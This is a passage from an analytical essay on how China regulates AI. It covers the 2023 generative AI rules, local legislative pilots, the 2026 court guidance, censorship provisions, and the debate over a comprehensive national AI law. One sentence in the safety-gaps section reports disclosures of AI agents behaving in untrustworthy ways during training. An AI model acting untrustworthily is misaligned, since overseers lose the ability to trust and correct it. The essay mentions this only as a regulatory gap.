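2. **Algorithm registration and security assessment.** Legislators should improve these systems, along with transparency requirements, and eventually move them from ministry rules into higher-level law.
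3. **Liability.** The law should divide responsibility between developers, providers and users, and give people who suffer harm better remedies.
4. **Global governance.** China should coordinate its AI legislation with changes in the international system and turn the Initiative into practical measures, while protecting national security.

The call for higher-level law responds to a real weakness in the existing rules. In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Zhong, 2026), an article from the prosecutors' newspaper, the lawyer Zeng Lin explains that a court can use the 2023 generative AI rules to judge how much care a company should have taken, but not as the direct legal basis for finding copyright infringement. The national legislature would therefore have to enact much of Zhi's programme, although it could amend existing statutes instead of passing an AI law.

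Zhi also wants legislation to emphasize innovation by tolerating error and providing regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed rules. In the same answer, he asks for strict protection of personal information and safeguards against discriminatory algorithms. He does not say which aim should prevail when they conflict.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other agencies in July, and they took effect on 15 August.

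The agencies narrowed the scope of the draft, which had covered both the development of generative AI products and their use in services for the public. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), the final text applies only to services for the public in mainland China and exempts research and companies' internal use. The draft would also have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. The final text instead requires them to take effective measures to improve the data.

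The agencies also softened the penalties. According to the accounting firm PwC (2023), they removed the draft's fines and the power to terminate a service. They can still suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a serious problem, and fines under other laws still apply.

Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, call the final regulation much more supportive than expected. They note that it appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged the big technology companies. Public comments probably improved the text, but the government's wish to revive business confidence may have mattered as much.

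The episode supports Zhi's argument that ministries can regulate a new product quickly and drop impractical requirements. But the "interim" rules are still in force more than three years later, and they have the same low legal rank.

### Local pilots and court practice

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), published in the Xinhua news agency's weekly magazine Outlook, lists a second wave of drafts in Jiangsu province and in cities including Nanjing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou. Jiangsu's draft would let people demand an explanation when an algorithm makes a decision affecting their rights in fields such as healthcare and finance. Hangzhou's draft targets employers who use AI as a pretext for dismissing staff.

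These differences could make the local laws useful experiments, but most are still drafts and have produced no results. Shenzhen has learned from its older law. Its legislators found that officials were better at publishing lists of possible AI uses than at putting them into practice, and the city adjusted its policies. But that lesson is about promoting AI and is of little help in controlling its risks. Experts and local lawmakers also told Outlook that liability, citizens' rights and cross-regional regulation need national law.

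*Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds, in case studies of self-driving cars and financial AI, that local experiments have grown into national standards. Self-driving cars may soon have rules in a statute. People's Daily reported in August 2026 on a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would require these cars to pass a test of their compliance with traffic rules before using the road. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for a car's traffic violations. A general AI law could hardly set such detailed rules for every industry.

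The Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, two months after Zhi's interview. Cheng (2026) points out in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that judges cannot use the lack of an AI law as a reason to refuse a case. The court ties liability to control, so a provider need not check every output in advance but must act when a rights holder reports an infringement. State broadcaster CCTV adds that liability generally requires fault. The guidance covers part of Zhi's third priority without a new statute, but a court cannot set up a regulator or order companies to test models before release.

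### From Chinese practice to "Chinese solutions"

Zhi comes closest to presenting Chinese AI law as a model at the end of his fourth priority, where he wants China to contribute "Chinese wisdom and solutions" (中国智慧与方案), a stock official phrase. He does not name a rule that would suit other countries. He also argues that China must choose its legislative path according to its national conditions, which weighs against using its law as a model because other countries would presumably have to do the same.

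Other writers go further. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023) presented the generative AI rules as China's solution two weeks after they took effect, before anyone could know whether they worked. Shen and Chen (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, want China's quick, use-specific domestic rules to spill over into international law and shape it. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) considers rapid responses to concrete problems the distinctive feature of China's approach.

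The method can be a model only if it works in China for reasons that other governments can reproduce. There is little evidence that it works. Zhong cites a university team's survey, which found that users had become nearly 40 percent more suspicious of content from unknown sources after China began requiring labels on AI-generated material in September 2025. In one fake-news case that the team worked on, labels helped cut tracing time from the usual 72 hours to 12. But Zhong does not name the university, one case proves little, and plenty of AI content still appears without labels.

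Other countries may also struggle to copy the method. The Chinese regulator could finish its 2023 rules in three months because it needed no parliamentary vote. It also has great power over the domestic companies that supply most of China's chatbots. Copying the method would be harder for a government that needs parliament to approve new obligations, or whose citizens mostly use foreign services.

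Foreign officials discussed their own plans at a November 2026 forum in Wuzhen whose theme included "China's Practice". China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026) reports that a Lao deputy minister described reviewing existing laws first and adding new ones where needed, which resembles Zhi's approach. A Brazilian government adviser wants clear obligations throughout the AI supply chain, which suggests broader legislation. The newspaper quotes neither as proposing to copy Chinese rules. In the Legal Daily interview, Dai makes the more modest claim that sound domestic law would help China earn international credibility, which is easier to defend.

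### Safety gaps and censorship

Zhong warns that "governance gaps" can open when each ministry regulates only its own field. The research exemption in the 2023 rules is a good example. Outlook mentions recent disclosures of AI agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training, which those rules do not cover. The rules' security assessments also apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a criterion that includes a popular chatbot but could miss a little-known model that helps hackers.

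Defenders can point to China's separate ethics review rules, which apply to AI research. Zhi wants regulators to make full use of existing law and add special rules for new problems. According to an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (2026), people who call for early, strict and all-round regulation treat different risks as if they would arrive together. This is a good reason not to regulate all AI alike, but a poor reason to leave the most capable models untested before release. A comprehensive law might not close the gap either, because legislators could copy the research exemption into it.

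The agencies relaxed much of the draft Interim Measures but kept its strict rules on political content. Article 4 requires "core socialist values" and forbids generating content that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image. It also forbids terrorist propaganda and ethnic hatred, which many other countries restrict. But a ban on damaging the national image can cover accurate criticism of the government, and other countries' restrictions on terrorist propaganda and ethnic hatred do not justify it.

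Zhi's proposal to give algorithm registration and security assessment more legal force would strengthen tools that the government also uses to control speech, though he does not discuss censorship in the interview. Another country could adopt registration without the political restrictions, but it would need a different way to decide which services to assess, such as whether they could cause physical or financial harm.

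### The case for a comprehensive law sooner

A research group at CASS, Zhi's own academy, published a comprehensive model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). By 2024, the editors of a Beihang University journal described support for faster AI legislation as the mainstream view among scholars, though its content was still disputed. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) complain, among other things, that current law doesn't make clear who the regulator is. Wang Yi (2026), who works at the same institute as Zhi, argues that scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice, and wants a dedicated AI law designed to build public trust.

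Sector rules are not always the lighter option for companies, because they can duplicate one another. Zhejiang University published an expert draft of an AI law in October 2026. Scholars quoted in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft responds to businesses' complaints about repeated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

Zhi's worry about vague principles applies best to a law that tries to settle everything. In 2024, Zhang Linghan proposed a law of general provisions that would be improved gradually. Such a law could name the regulator and set basic duties while sector rules supplied the detail, so it is compatible with Zhang's later praise for targeted regulation. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University recommends "moving fast in small steps",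 which is closer to Zhi's view.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an early law would make mistakes hard to correct. But China's legislature can change statutes quickly. In November 2026 it amended fifteen laws with a single decision, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies and people harmed by AI have to rely on general laws and court guidance until a law passes.

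### The national law in late 2026

China still had no national AI law in November 2026. In May the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan was more cautious, listing the subject for research and drafting, with review depending on circumstances. *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (MLex, 2026) reports that an April article by Wang Hongyu, a legislative official, also pointed to a tailored approach.

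The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster work on the AI law in July and again on 3 November. In November, its official Wang Ruomeng also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, Caixin reports. The government thus plans to work on the comprehensive law and the targeted rules at the same time, following the sequence Zhi recommends less closely.

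The legislature's standing committee ended its next session on 6 November without passing an AI law, but it ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization.
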